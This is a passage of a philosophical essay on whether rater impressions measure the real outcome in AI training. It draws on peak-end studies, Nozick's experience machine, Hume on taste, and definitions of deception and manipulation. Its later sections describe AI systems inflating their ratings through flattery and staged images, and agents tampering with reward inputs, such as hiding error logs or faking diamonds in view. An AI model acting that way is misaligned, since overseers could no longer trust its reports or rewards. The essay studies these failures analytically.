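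Throughout each trial, the students also adjusted a control to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds, the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the long trial included essentially all the pain of the short one and added more. The choice depended on whether the ending felt better. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last half-minute, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. When the researchers repeated the experiment without having students report their discomfort during the trials, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

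Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by a pattern they had found before. People's overall judgement of an episode is close to the average of its worst and last moments, and the episode's duration has little effect. In an earlier study, people judged episodes from another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. One episode had ratings of 2, 5 and 8, and another had 2, 5, 8 and 4. People judged the second episode much less unpleasant, even though its ratings add up to 19 and those of the first add up to 15. The average of the worst and last ratings is 6 for the second episode and 8 for the first.

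Psychologists describe this as a gap between experienced utility, which is the sum of how good or bad each moment feels, and remembered utility, which is how good or bad the episode seems afterwards. Because of this gap, the evaluation can still be inflated even if only experience matters. Let X be the total pleasure a person feels and M the total they later believe they felt. When v is zero, the error in the evaluation is M − X, which can be positive or negative. A system can therefore raise M without raising X.

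The cold-water choice closely resembles the comparisons used in RLHF, because the students went through both options and then said which they preferred. By the usual formula, a reward model trained on their choices would score the longer trial about 0.8 points above the shorter one, and reinforcement learning would favour the extra half-minute of pain. A chatbot trained the same way might learn to end a tedious conversation with its best joke.

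Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea on 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale) and remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the other patients. That difference could easily have been due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and its findings.

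The hospital trial is weaker evidence of a conflict between experience and memory than the cold-water study. The modified procedure lasted only about a minute longer on average, and the average pain was about the same in both groups. Patients' memories also correlated more strongly with the average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). But they barely correlated with the procedure's length (0.10).

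Replacing the audience with an outside evaluator may not help. Kahneman and colleagues mention an earlier colonoscopy study where doctors and nurses judged patients' overall discomfort without seeing the patients' ratings. The staff's judgements also followed the worst and final moments and ignored the duration. Pleasant experiences may follow a similar pattern. When people watched short films on subjects ranging from playing penguins to an amputation, a film's length didn't help predict their overall rating.

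Kahneman and colleagues regard the preference for the longer trial as a mistake. Most students said that it had caused less discomfort overall, which was false, and none mentioned any advantage that justified the extra pain. The researchers also doubt that the students would have kept their hands in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. The diagnosis is less convincing for a story. A reader who forgives a slow middle because of a wonderful ending may remember the boredom well but care about how the story is built.

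Anyone who wants the impression to be the outcome has to choose between experience and memory. If experience is the outcome, a rating can be wrong, because it is again only evidence of what the person experienced. Choosing memory may make the rating right by definition, but then adding pain to a medical procedure can count as an improvement. Kahneman and colleagues raise this as a problem about consent. Few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain for the sake of a better memory, yet patients who had been through both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one, with the extra pain. The researchers suspect there may be no simple answer to which preference should count.

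### The experience machine

A more radical objection is that even if people know exactly what they experience, experience is not all they want. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person might like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person floats in a tank and believes the events are really happening. Every two years, they come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences. Nozick asks whether anyone should plug in for life, and expects most readers to refuse.

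Nozick gives several reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and Nozick thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. The machine also confines them to a world made by people, with no contact with any deeper reality. If hedonism were true, none of this could make life in the tank worse for the person living it.

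In a later version, from 1989, Nozick adds a case without a machine. An artist is proud of their work because critics and friends admire it, but they are only pretending and laugh behind the artist's back. The artist never finds out. Nozick argues that such a person wants the admiration to be real, and takes pleasure in it because they think it is. People who show their paintings to a flattering chatbot may be in much the same position.

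The objection is to the claim that nothing but pleasure matters in a whole life. Nozick accepts that a machine might provide harmless pleasure in limited doses, so the objection doesn't show that a joke must do more than amuse. But the artist's case is a problem for any task where people are pleased because they believe something about the world, as is often true of praise, advice and companionship.

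### Do people really prefer reality?

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. But their reasons often made their answers a poor test of hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused did not accept the terms of the scenario, for example because they worried that the machine might break down.

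De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, suggests that refusals may reflect status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. In earlier experiments, De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose to leave when they knew nothing about their real life, compared with 13% when it meant a maximum-security prison and 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

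The drop from 84% fits status quo bias, but the reversed question is also biased, because it makes staying in the machine the status quo. About half the students still wanted to leave in two of the three versions, though some may have hoped for a better life outside. The prison figure came from only 24 students and is also hard to interpret, since someone can value reality but not enough to live in prison for it.

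Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions by asking what would be best for a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine and had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences there. About 55% of the students said he should choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that the machine offers Boris much more pleasure along with the illusion, so a person could value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighs it.

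Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 said Boris should choose reality, and seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the survey for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

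A harder problem for Rowland is that Boris gave up nothing for reality, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure counts should choose it, just in case it has some value. The survey can't distinguish this caution from a strong attachment to the truth. The hedonists Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect instead that people prefer the real life for moral reasons, because it contributes something to the world. Rowland told people to ignore the effects on others, but they may not have managed to.

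Together, the experiments suggest that many people put some value on reality but would trade it for enough pleasure. In the storytelling formula, v is above zero for these people, and its size matters. Philosophers once used the machine to dismiss hedonism more confidently than these results support, but the results don't support setting v to zero for everyone either.

### How hedonists reply

Silverstein accepts that people care about more than their experiences but denies that this refutes hedonism. When people say that something "matters" to them, they may mean that they care about it or that it makes their life go better. Someone can care whether it rains today without rain being good for them in itself. In the same way, Nozick's artist can want sincere admiration and fail to get it without being worse off. People's refusal to enter the machine shows what they want, but a further argument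 is needed to show that getting it is good for them.

In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp calls the machine a distraction. Crisp imagines a better one, in which many people share a virtual world, make choices and have relationships. They can climb a virtual Kilimanjaro that demands as much planning and skill as the real mountain. If a virtual world can provide all this, Crisp finds it hard to see why being in the real one should matter. The serious objection to hedonism is then the much older one that pleasure isn't the only thing good for people.

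Crisp's reply works best against the example of the tank and electrodes. Nozick's artist already lives in the real world, and the pretence would be just as troubling if everyone involved moved to a virtual one. A consistent hedonist has to say that the deception leaves the artist no worse off as long as it never reduces the artist's pleasure. Silverstein's distinction makes that position coherent, but many people will still find it hard to believe.

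### An AI that produces satisfaction directly

Suppose an AI system could produce amusement directly, with a drug or a brain implant, instead of telling a joke. If the impression is the whole outcome, this is just as good as the joke, and better if it works more reliably.

People's reactions to such a possibility depend on how researchers describe it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hindriks and Douven found that the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53% when a pill replaced Nozick's machine. The pill changes how people feel but leaves their perception of the world intact. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides constant pleasure without a virtual world. Only 5.3% called it a good future to aim for. Some may have imagined that it would be boring, although the scenario rules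 this out. Some may also have been making a moral judgement about humanity instead of asking what would be good for each person.

Hedonists can accept direct satisfaction as good for the recipient, provided that it increases pleasure over the person's life. The cold-water study shows why a high rating wouldn't establish this. Hedonists may also object to the effects on others, since someone who wants to maximise everyone's happiness could often do more good by staying unplugged and helping other people.

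Defenders of consumer choice can rule out the drug more easily, because a client who asks for a joke hasn't asked for a drug. But this defense is weaker if the system can also change what the client wants, since it could make the drug attractive and then supply it on request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when a person's preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what it means to be aligned with them. They would instead hold an AI assistant to standards for a good assistant, which the people it affects would have to agree on. Those standards could forbid the drug even when the client asks for it.

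*LLMs and Literature* excludes direct satisfaction for a different reason. It holds that it matters little whether a person or a machine produced a text, but there has to be a text, and the reader's thoughts and feelings have to come from reading it. On this view, a pill that causes grief isn't a good elegy, even if the grief feels exactly the same, because the impression is only part of the outcome.

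## Letting a suitable judge's response be the outcome

On the third answer, a joke or a poem exists to affect people, but not everyone's reaction counts. A joke is funny if it would amuse suitable people in suitable conditions. A rater who is tired or new to this kind of joke may miss what is funny about it, or laugh at something that isn't. The outcome is therefore how suitable people would respond, while the actual rater's response is the appearance.

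### What it is to be red, or good, or funny

Colour is the usual model for "response-dependent" concepts, which involve people's responses. The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, gives the rough definition that something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. A particular person can still get the colour wrong. A white shirt looks orange under some street lamps, but nobody concludes that it has changed colour. Pettit adds that we must be able to describe the normal conditions independently. If they were just whatever conditions make people see the right colour, the definition would be empty.

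Philosophers have given similar accounts of value. In 1952, Roderick Firth explained moral judgements as claims about what an ideal observer would approve of. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine everything vividly, is impartial, calm and consistent, and is otherwise normal. The theories in Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) analyse value as what people would be disposed to favour under suitable conditions. In his paper there (reprinted as Lewis 1999), Lewis defines values as the things we would be inclined to value in ideal conditions, then asks who "we" are and which conditions are ideal.

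What makes a judge suitable has to vary with the subject. Firth's observer might be a good judge of a theft but would be a bad judge of comedy, because an observer who knows every fact would know each punchline in advance.

### Hume's five marks

The classic attempt to describe a suitable judge of writing is David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), which starts from a conflict within common sense. People say there is no disputing about tastes, because a feeling doesn't refer to anything beyond itself and so can't be false. Yet anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume agrees that beauty exists only in the mind, but holds that certain qualities in objects are naturally suited to please us. They can fail to please when something is wrong with the person, just as food tastes odd to someone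 with a fever.

Hume illustrates the point with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key shows that the two men had noticed something real. But Windsor (2023) points out in *Not Circular* that nothing in the story connects the taste of leather with the quality of the wine. Someone could detect the leather and like it.

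Hume thinks that a true judge needs five things and that the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. The last column of the table applies his list to people who rate AI-written work.

| Mark of a true judge | What happens without it, according to Hume | A possible effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | The critic notices only the more obvious qualities | A rater hears the rhymes but misses the false note in the last line |
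| Practice | The verdict is confused and hesitant | A rater who never reads poetry chooses almost at random |
| Comparison | The critic admires the most frivolous beauties | A rater mistakes a stock image for an original one |
| Freedom from prejudice | The critic's own situation distorts the response | A rater marks down a eulogy because of the family's religion |
| Good sense | The critic can't follow the design and reasoning | A rater enjoys each paragraph of a story whose plot makes no sense |

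Even a good judge needs the right conditions, including a calm mind and full attention. Hume recommends reading a work more than once, because a first reading involves a "flutter or hurry of thought" that confuses the response. He also describes a florid, superficial beauty that pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. A rater who has two minutes for each story will often judge such writing before its appeal fades.

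### A formula for the true return

Let R(x, person, conditions) be how rewarding a person finds a work x when they meet it in certain conditions. The true return is then

G(x) = average of R(x, judge, suitable conditions) over all suitable judges.

A rater who treats their own enjoyment as the measure of quality reports something else:

G_obs(x) = R(x, rater, actual conditions).

The error is the difference between the rater's score and a suitable judge's. Suppose a hurried rater gives a florid story 8 and a plain one 6, while suitable judges would give the florid story 3 and the plain one 6. By the usual formula, the rater will prefer the florid story about 88% of the time, and a suitable judge would prefer the plain one about 95% of the time. With the plain story as the reference, the florid one raises the overestimation error from 0 to 5 and the observation return from 6 to 8, which makes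 it a case of deceptive inflation as Lang and colleagues define it. Under the second answer, the florid story would be better.

Unlike the evaluator in the software installation example, this rater can see all of the work. The rater doesn't know how people with more time and experience would respond to it, but can sometimes guess without sharing their taste. Someone who loves the florid story may still suspect that experienced readers would tire of it, so a developer could ask raters to predict those readers' response instead of giving their own preference. The formula also assumes that we can compare different people's enjoyment on a single scale, which is hard to establish.

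The phrase "would respond" causes a further difficulty, which Johnston noticed in the case of colour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* illustrates it with a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. The chameleon is red, but it would look green in good conditions because switching on the light makes it turn green.

An expert who took the user's place in a conversation with a chatbot would ask different questions and get different replies, so the expert has to judge the conversation the user actually had. This problem doesn't arise with a poem, which is the same whoever reads it. A second reading may help someone judge a poem, as Hume advises, but it removes the surprise from a joke, so a joke should be judged on first hearing.

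The philosopher Crispin Wright avoids the chameleon problem by connecting truth with best opinion only when the good conditions actually hold. That restriction is too strict for training because it would leave the many responses that only hurried raters ever see without a true return.

### Do good judges detect quality or create it?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love exactly those actions that are pious. Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks they are pious because the gods love them. The same question applies to taste. Good judges may admire a poem because it is good, so that their opinion tracks its quality, or the poem may be good because they admire it, so that their opinion determines its quality.

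Wright has four tests for deciding when best opinion fixes the truth, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains:

- Anyone who has the concept can tell just by thinking about it that best opinion and truth agree.
- The description of good conditions has real content, and doesn't amount to "whatever it takes to be right".
- The description doesn't assume any of the facts that the judges are supposed to settle.
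- No other explanation accounts for the agreement better.

Wright thinks colour passes these tests. Shape fails, mainly because measurement can show that a shape judged by eye is wrong, and nobody can know just by thinking that the two methods will agree. Moral judgement fails because a suitable judge of morality must have the right moral principles, so we can't describe the judge without already assuming moral facts.

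Taste may fail for the same reason. If we describe the judge as someone with good taste, we have assumed an answer to the question the judge was supposed to settle, namely which sonnets are good. We could instead describe someone who has read 200 sonnets, reads the one being judged twice and doesn't know who wrote it. We then assume nothing about which sonnets are good, but we also can't be sure this reader will be right.

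If judges only detect quality, even the best panel can be mistaken, and it makes sense to look for other evidence, like the key in the cask. If their verdict determines quality, there is nothing further to find. According to *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson, who defends a modern version of Hume's view, prefers the first account. Both accounts allow the hurried rater to be wrong, so a developer who wants to correct that rater needn't choose between them.

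The choice of judges matters more if AI systems change people's taste. Suppose that years of AI-written fiction teach everyone to love florid images. Wright holds that the judgements of observers as they actually are determine colours, so tomatoes would still be red if everyone became colour-blind. If we treated taste the same way and kept today's judges as the standard, a system couldn't improve its stories merely by changing its readers' taste. But those readers might reasonably ask why the tastes of 2026 should be the standard for them. Similarly, Lewis denies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but concedes that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying it.

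### Finding the judges without going in a circle

Hume's critics have long accused him of circularity. In Peter Kivy's version of the charge, which Windsor sets out, good art is what good critics approve of, good critics are those with the five marks, and people with the five marks are those who approve of good art.

Windsor thinks the charge of circularity doesn't apply to most of the marks of a good judge. We can check someone's good sense and freedom from prejudice without mentioning art, and practice and comparison require only experience of a wide range of works, including bad ones. Delicacy is a harder case because it means noticing the qualities naturally fitted to please or displease, and we seem to need delicate judges to tell us which qualities these are.

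Windsor's solution is the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome, and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. Such works are examples of success that don't depend on the word of any special group of critics. People can draw rough rules from them and use these to test a critic's delicacy. Windsor imagines two visitors arguing about paintings by Caravaggio. One points out that a disciple's receding hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large. The other accepts the rule about proportion but hadn't noticed the hand. If this keeps happening, the second visitor has good reason to admit that the first has more delicate taste.

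A developer could choose raters in a similar way, by slightly spoiling a line in each of several well-loved poems and seeing who notices. This would show that a rater can detect familiar faults. It would be weaker evidence of how well they judge a new style, since an oversized hand may be a fault in a baroque painting but not in a cubist one.

The test of time is also slow, so we can't yet apply it to anything a language model wrote this year. It isn't entirely reliable either. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-17th century until the early 20th, when the critic Roberto Longhi helped to revive his reputation.

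A deeper problem is explaining why these five marks are the right ones. Hume thought that everyone would agree on their value. Windsor doubts this, suggesting that people may best appreciate some dance music when they are too intoxicated to have much good sense. Windsor proposes a revised theory with several "worlds" of taste, each with its own good works and good critics.

Suitable judges may also disagree within one of these worlds. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls such disagreement a recurring problem for theories of this kind. Hume accepted some of it as blameless. A reader might prefer Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50, without being wrong at any age. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) interprets the judges' joint verdict as including their blameless differences rather than as unanimous.

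The average in the formula for G hides these differences. If half the judges would give a poem 10 and the other half 0, it scores 5, the same as a poem that every judge would give 5. A developer who keeps the individual scores can offer the first poem to the people who would love it.

### Why should an ordinary reader care?

Levinson holds that a work's aesthetic value is its capacity to give rewarding experiences to ideal critics, people able to appreciate masterpieces fully. In a 2002 paper, he argued that other people have reason to care about these critics' responses because the critics can guide them to more rewarding experiences. If you like one poem, but those who know poetry best get far more from another, you have some reason to try the other one.

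Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, describes Oliver, who loves Proust, Morandi and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart and Monet. An ideal critic called Oscar tells him that by perfecting his taste he could enjoy all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted, but he might refuse because he fears losing his connection with the works he loves.

Levinson worried that people who perfected their taste would all end up with the same preferences. Riggle doubts that this matters, since most people are delighted to meet someone who loves the same music. Oliver stands to lose an attachment, much as someone who moves away may lose a friend. Riggle also quotes the painter Charles Burchfield, who so loved the countryside around his home that he didn't envy Italians their skies.

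This is an objection to making the critic's taste an ideal for everyone, and Levinson's definition of value can still be right. Oliver could accept that Mozart wrote the better music and still want to hear Radiohead. But the objection is serious for anyone training an AI system to serve people like Oliver. If he asks it for a song, the critics' response may be a good measure of the song's quality but not of whether the system has done what he wanted.

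### Cheap tricks and featureless spheres

In a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers a theory of taste that needs no ideal critics. He begins with fiction by two language models, R1 and an experimental OpenAI model. Drawing on the blogger nostalgebraist's catalogue of their habits, he says they rely on the "eyeball kick", a flashy phrase that grabs the reader's attention. In one example, a woman finds that her shadow has come loose and is lying under the kitchen table "like a serpent made of smoke".

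Alexander thinks developers probably trained both models with RLHF, using raters who had little training themselves. A model with limited ability, under strong pressure to impress such raters, will learn easy tricks. It can memorise 20 or 30 literary-sounding words, such as "echo" and "whisper", and repeatedly join something abstract to something concrete. Alexander sees the same process in the exam essays of Kenyan schoolchildren, who learned to open with a proverb and to write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked".

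On this theory, bad taste is the overuse of easy tricks that nearly everyone naturally likes, until people who know the form well find them irritating. Good taste means avoiding these tricks so that people can attend to subtler patterns. Alexander's twin toddlers are a good example of an untrained audience. Art for small children is full of rainbows, sparkles, cute animals and smiles, which are easy to make and delight toddlers.

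Hume describes much the same thing when he writes of a florid beauty that pleases at first and then palls. But Hume thinks the first reading confuses the response, whereas Alexander finds little wrong with some of the models' phrases except that they turn up every three sentences. This difference matters for training. Suppose the first florid story is worth 8 to a reader and the twentieth is worth 3. A rater who reads only one such story and gives it 8 has made no mistake about it, but training on many ratings like this will still teach the model to write the same way every time. Somebody has to read a lot of the model's work to notice the fault, which is one way to get what Hume calls practice and comparison.

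Alexander then argues against the theory. If artists give up all the easy tricks, and then all the moderately easy ones, they are left with techniques that only ten geniuses can use and only ten connoisseurs can enjoy. Nearly everyone will then find nearly everything ugly. Alexander likes colourful buildings with dragons on the roof, can't see the appeal of much modern architecture, and doesn't consider this a character flaw.

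Alexander next imagines a superintelligence that finds even the most sophisticated human art crude. In five minutes it can produce a million designs of the kind architecture critics admire. The only work it respects looks to us like a featureless sphere, because the changes in texture are too fine for any human to perceive. Alexander asks whether we would then have to stop enjoying the greatest human artists. If we wouldn't, it is unclear why we should listen when a human expert makes the same argument about the art we like.

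Alexander thinks the best defence of taste is that sophisticated people get more pleasure from their art than others get from gimmicks. He is sceptical because people with refined taste spend much of their time complaining about each other's work, while his daughter gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than he can remember getting from anything.

A follower of Hume can answer the point about the superintelligence by saying that Hume's standard rests on what pleases human beings when nothing interferes, so a mind of another kind isn't a suitable judge of human art. A human expert is different, because an ordinary reader could come to share the expert's response by reading more, and that gives the reader some reason to listen. But the reader might not be happier afterwards, since the expert may have lost the ability to enjoy what the reader enjoys now.

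### A thriller for commuters

The same reply works among humans if the intended audience determines who is a suitable judge. A thriller for commuters should then grip commuters, and it doesn't matter if it bores a professor of literature. Hume partly allows for this. He says an orator must consider a particular audience's opinions, passions and prejudices, and a critic from another country must imagine being in that audience to judge the speech properly. An expert can therefore still judge the thriller, but has to judge it as something to read on a train.

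Outcome and appearance remain distinct even when the suitable judge is not an expert. The suitable judge of a thriller could be a commuter who often reads the genre and finishes the book, while the actual rater may see only the first chapter. That rater will overrate a book that opens well and then gets worse, and underrate one that starts slowly.

This reply means a work no longer has a single true return. "Choo Choo Train" is excellent for toddlers and dreadful for their parents, and neither verdict is more correct. But Hume wanted to say that Milton is better than Ogilby, not just better for people who read Milton.

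The difference between outcome and appearance also shrinks as we describe the audience more realistically. Many commuters are tired, so perhaps the suitable judge should be tired too. Many read only one thriller a year and give up halfway. If we keep adjusting the judge to match, the judge becomes whoever happens to be reading, in whatever state they are in, and the third answer becomes the same as the second.

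A developer who chooses the audience after seeing the ratings can excuse almost any result. If a chatbot writes flattering poems, the developer can say that they were for people who like flattery. Under Wright's third test, we may not pick out the judges by their liking for the work, so the developer would have to describe the audience in other terms, such as adults who asked for honest comments on their poetry, and then find out how those people respond.

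Persuasion is harder. Hume says that the purpose of eloquence is to persuade, and that we should judge a work by how well it achieves its purpose. Suppose a speech wins over its intended audience by playing on their prejudices. A critic who adopts that audience's point of view, as Hume advises, will find that the speech works very well.

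## Asking how the impression was produced

Under the fourth answer, one can object to such a speech by asking how it won the audience over. Their conviction is a real success if it comes from a good argument and fitting examples, but not if it comes from false statistics or stirred-up prejudice, however strongly they feel it. The same would apply to the comfort a eulogy gives or the affection a companion chatbot inspires.

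To apply this, we need to know which causes count as false signals or exploited weaknesses. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several definitions of deception and of manipulation, and one case shows how they differ. Suppose a charity that feeds starving children writes its fundraising letters with an AI system, which the developers trained on how much people donated. One letter describes a famine accurately, but the girl in the photograph above the text is a well-fed child actor made up to look hungry. The picture makes readers feel pity, and they donate. The pity is part of what the charity wanted, since the letter is meant to move people as well as inform them.

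### Definitions based on false belief

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The donors falsely believe that the girl is starving, and the training rewarded donations, not accuracy. The letter therefore counts as deceptive if it belongs to a regular pattern of using staged pictures, but not if this was a single accident. The system needn't have beliefs or goals, because Park and colleagues ask only whether people would call the same pattern deceptive in a human being. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), describes the false beliefs as securing outcomes that benefit the system. Here the children get the food, so the letter fits that description only if a training reward counts as a benefit.

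*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) sets a stricter standard. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. In the paper's example game, a weak player defends its position as a strong one would, and the opponent decides not to attack. If the opponent were not going to attack either way, the weak player would retreat, as an honest weak player does. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, which is what "intentionally" means here.

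The same question applies to the letter. Suppose donors would give the same amount whatever the picture showed. If the system would then switch to a real photograph, it was using the staged one to get donations, and the first condition holds. If it would keep the staged one, perhaps because that was the only picture it had, the first condition fails. The third condition fails if the photographer fooled the system too.

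Under both definitions, the false belief counts even if a donor doesn't care who the girl is. Lang and colleagues' overestimation error would exclude such a belief because the belief doesn't affect the return. But both definitions concern only beliefs, so we can't use them to judge when a letter arouses pity unfairly without saying or showing anything false.

### Definitions based on manipulation

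Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat deception as one kind of manipulation. Someone can also manipulate with the truth. If I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about several recent crashes, all of them real. Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition. They describe four things that a definition might include, each with its own problems:

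- **Incentive.** Influencing people raises the system's reward in training, as pity does here by raising donations. But a system can have an incentive that it never acts on, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance.
- **Intent.** The behaviour looks like part of a plan to achieve something. This excludes a staged picture that the system tried once at random, but researchers disagree about how to test for intent.
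- **Covertness.** People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The donors know that the letter is asking for money, but they don't know that the girl is acting.
- **Harm.** In one version, the person would have been better off without the influence. That is hard to say of a donor who gave an affordable sum to a good cause.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary. They are more doubtful about harm, because people disagree about which changes in a person's beliefs and preferences are harmful. They also mention a definition by Kenton and colleagues that could lead someone to wrongly condemn a story for playing on the emotions. A developer who adopted it for creative writing would penalise much of what readers want.

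Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that the central feature of manipulation is hidden influence. They imagine that you love martinis but have good reason not to drink. Some friends tempt you openly by parading the finest martinis in front of you, so the decision is still your own. Other friends secretly try to keep you sober by posting articles about alcohol and weight gain where you will see them. These friends manipulate you, even though you agree that you shouldn't drink. By this standard, the staged photograph is manipulative because it undermines an assumption donors normally rely on, that the child in a charity's picture needs its help. Most hidden influences also exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions, and Susser and colleagues worry more about those aimed at a particular person's weaknesses.

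Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead locates the wrong in the influencer's intention. People have three "levers" (belief, desire and emotion), and to manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from what you think is its ideal setting. Describing starving children in vivid detail is therefore not manipulative if you think their plight deserves the sadness you want to arouse. One of Noggle's examples of manipulation is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads such as large salaries. The letter with the staged photograph brings donors' pity closer to what the charity thinks the famine deserves, but it is still manipulative because it gives them a false belief.

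Noggle's account implies, surprisingly, that a sincere racist who stirs up a racial fear is not manipulating the audience, while a speaker who thinks the fear is baseless is. Noggle adds that what the sincere racist does may be even worse. A language model trained on ratings may have no opinion about which fears are justified, so it is unclear how the account applies to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018; current version 2026) describes several responses to this problem. One could drop the requirement of intent, conclude that such systems don't manipulate anyone, or say that they manipulate only in a looser sense. One could also define manipulation as influencing people without caring how the influence works, and blame the designer for the carelessness. The last option fits the charity's system well, since its developers rewarded donations and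 never checked how the system was getting them.

Two changes to the letter reveal the disagreements. In one, a caption clearly states that the girl is an actor. In the other, all the photographs are real, but the system secretly picks the child who looks most like the donor's own.

| Account | Staged picture with a caption | Real picture secretly matched to the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues; *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* | Not deceptive | Not deceptive, unless donors assume that everyone gets the same picture |
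| Carroll and colleagues | Persuasion, if donors notice the caption and willingly go along | Incentive and covertness are present, but harm is doubtful |
| Susser and colleagues | Not manipulative | Manipulative, and more worrying because it is targeted |
| Noggle | Not manipulative, if the sender thinks the pity is deserved | Manipulative, if the sender thinks the likeness shouldn't matter |

A developer can check for false beliefs fairly easily by finding out whether the girl was really starving. But that check would miss the matched pictures, which many donors would resent if they knew about the matching. To catch those, the developer needs information about what donors understood or what the sender intended.

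The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why few philosophers would avoid these questions by condemning every influence that doesn't work through reasoning. That rule would condemn rhyme, as well as graphic warnings about smoking and smart clothes at a job interview. The warnings and the clothes can work on people without telling them anything new, but neither seems manipulative.

### Influence diagrams and input tampering

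Influence diagrams show how a system's choices can affect its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses nodes for the system's decisions, chance events and the goals the system is optimising. Arrows show which nodes affect which, and dotted arrows show what information the system has when it decides. In the paper's example, a program recommends how many calories someone should eat to improve their fitness. The best amount depends on the person's physical activity, but the program receives only a step count. The diagram therefore has arrows from the recommendation to fitness, from activity to fitness and from activity to the step count, and a dotted arrow from the step count to the recommendation.

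A system can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its goal. The program has no reason to change the step count, because no path leads to it from the program's recommendation. A path makes such a reason possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the effect along the path may be zero.

In the software installation task from Lang and colleagues, two paths lead from the agent's choice of commands to its reward:

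choice → state of the software → log → rating

choice → what the log records → log → rating

The developer wants the agent to earn its reward by the first path. Hiding error messages uses the second. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of problem input tampering, because the agent interferes with the information that goes into the reward. They write the observation as

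O = O(S; Θ),

where S contains the features of the world that matter to the task and Θ determines how those features appear. In their illustration, an agent has to push diamonds into a goal area, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees there. It can see only four squares at a time. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a little picture taped to the camera lens. An agent that fills all four squares with fakes and then walks to the goal area gets the maximum reward without moving a real diamond.

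An agent has to turn its head to do its job, and this changes its view without being tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that an agent tampers only if it changes the relation between the task's features and the observation "beyond its intended range of variation". The camera's rules don't determine that range. An agent that holds up a photograph of a diamond is tampering because its task was about real diamonds, even though the camera still accurately records what is in front of it.

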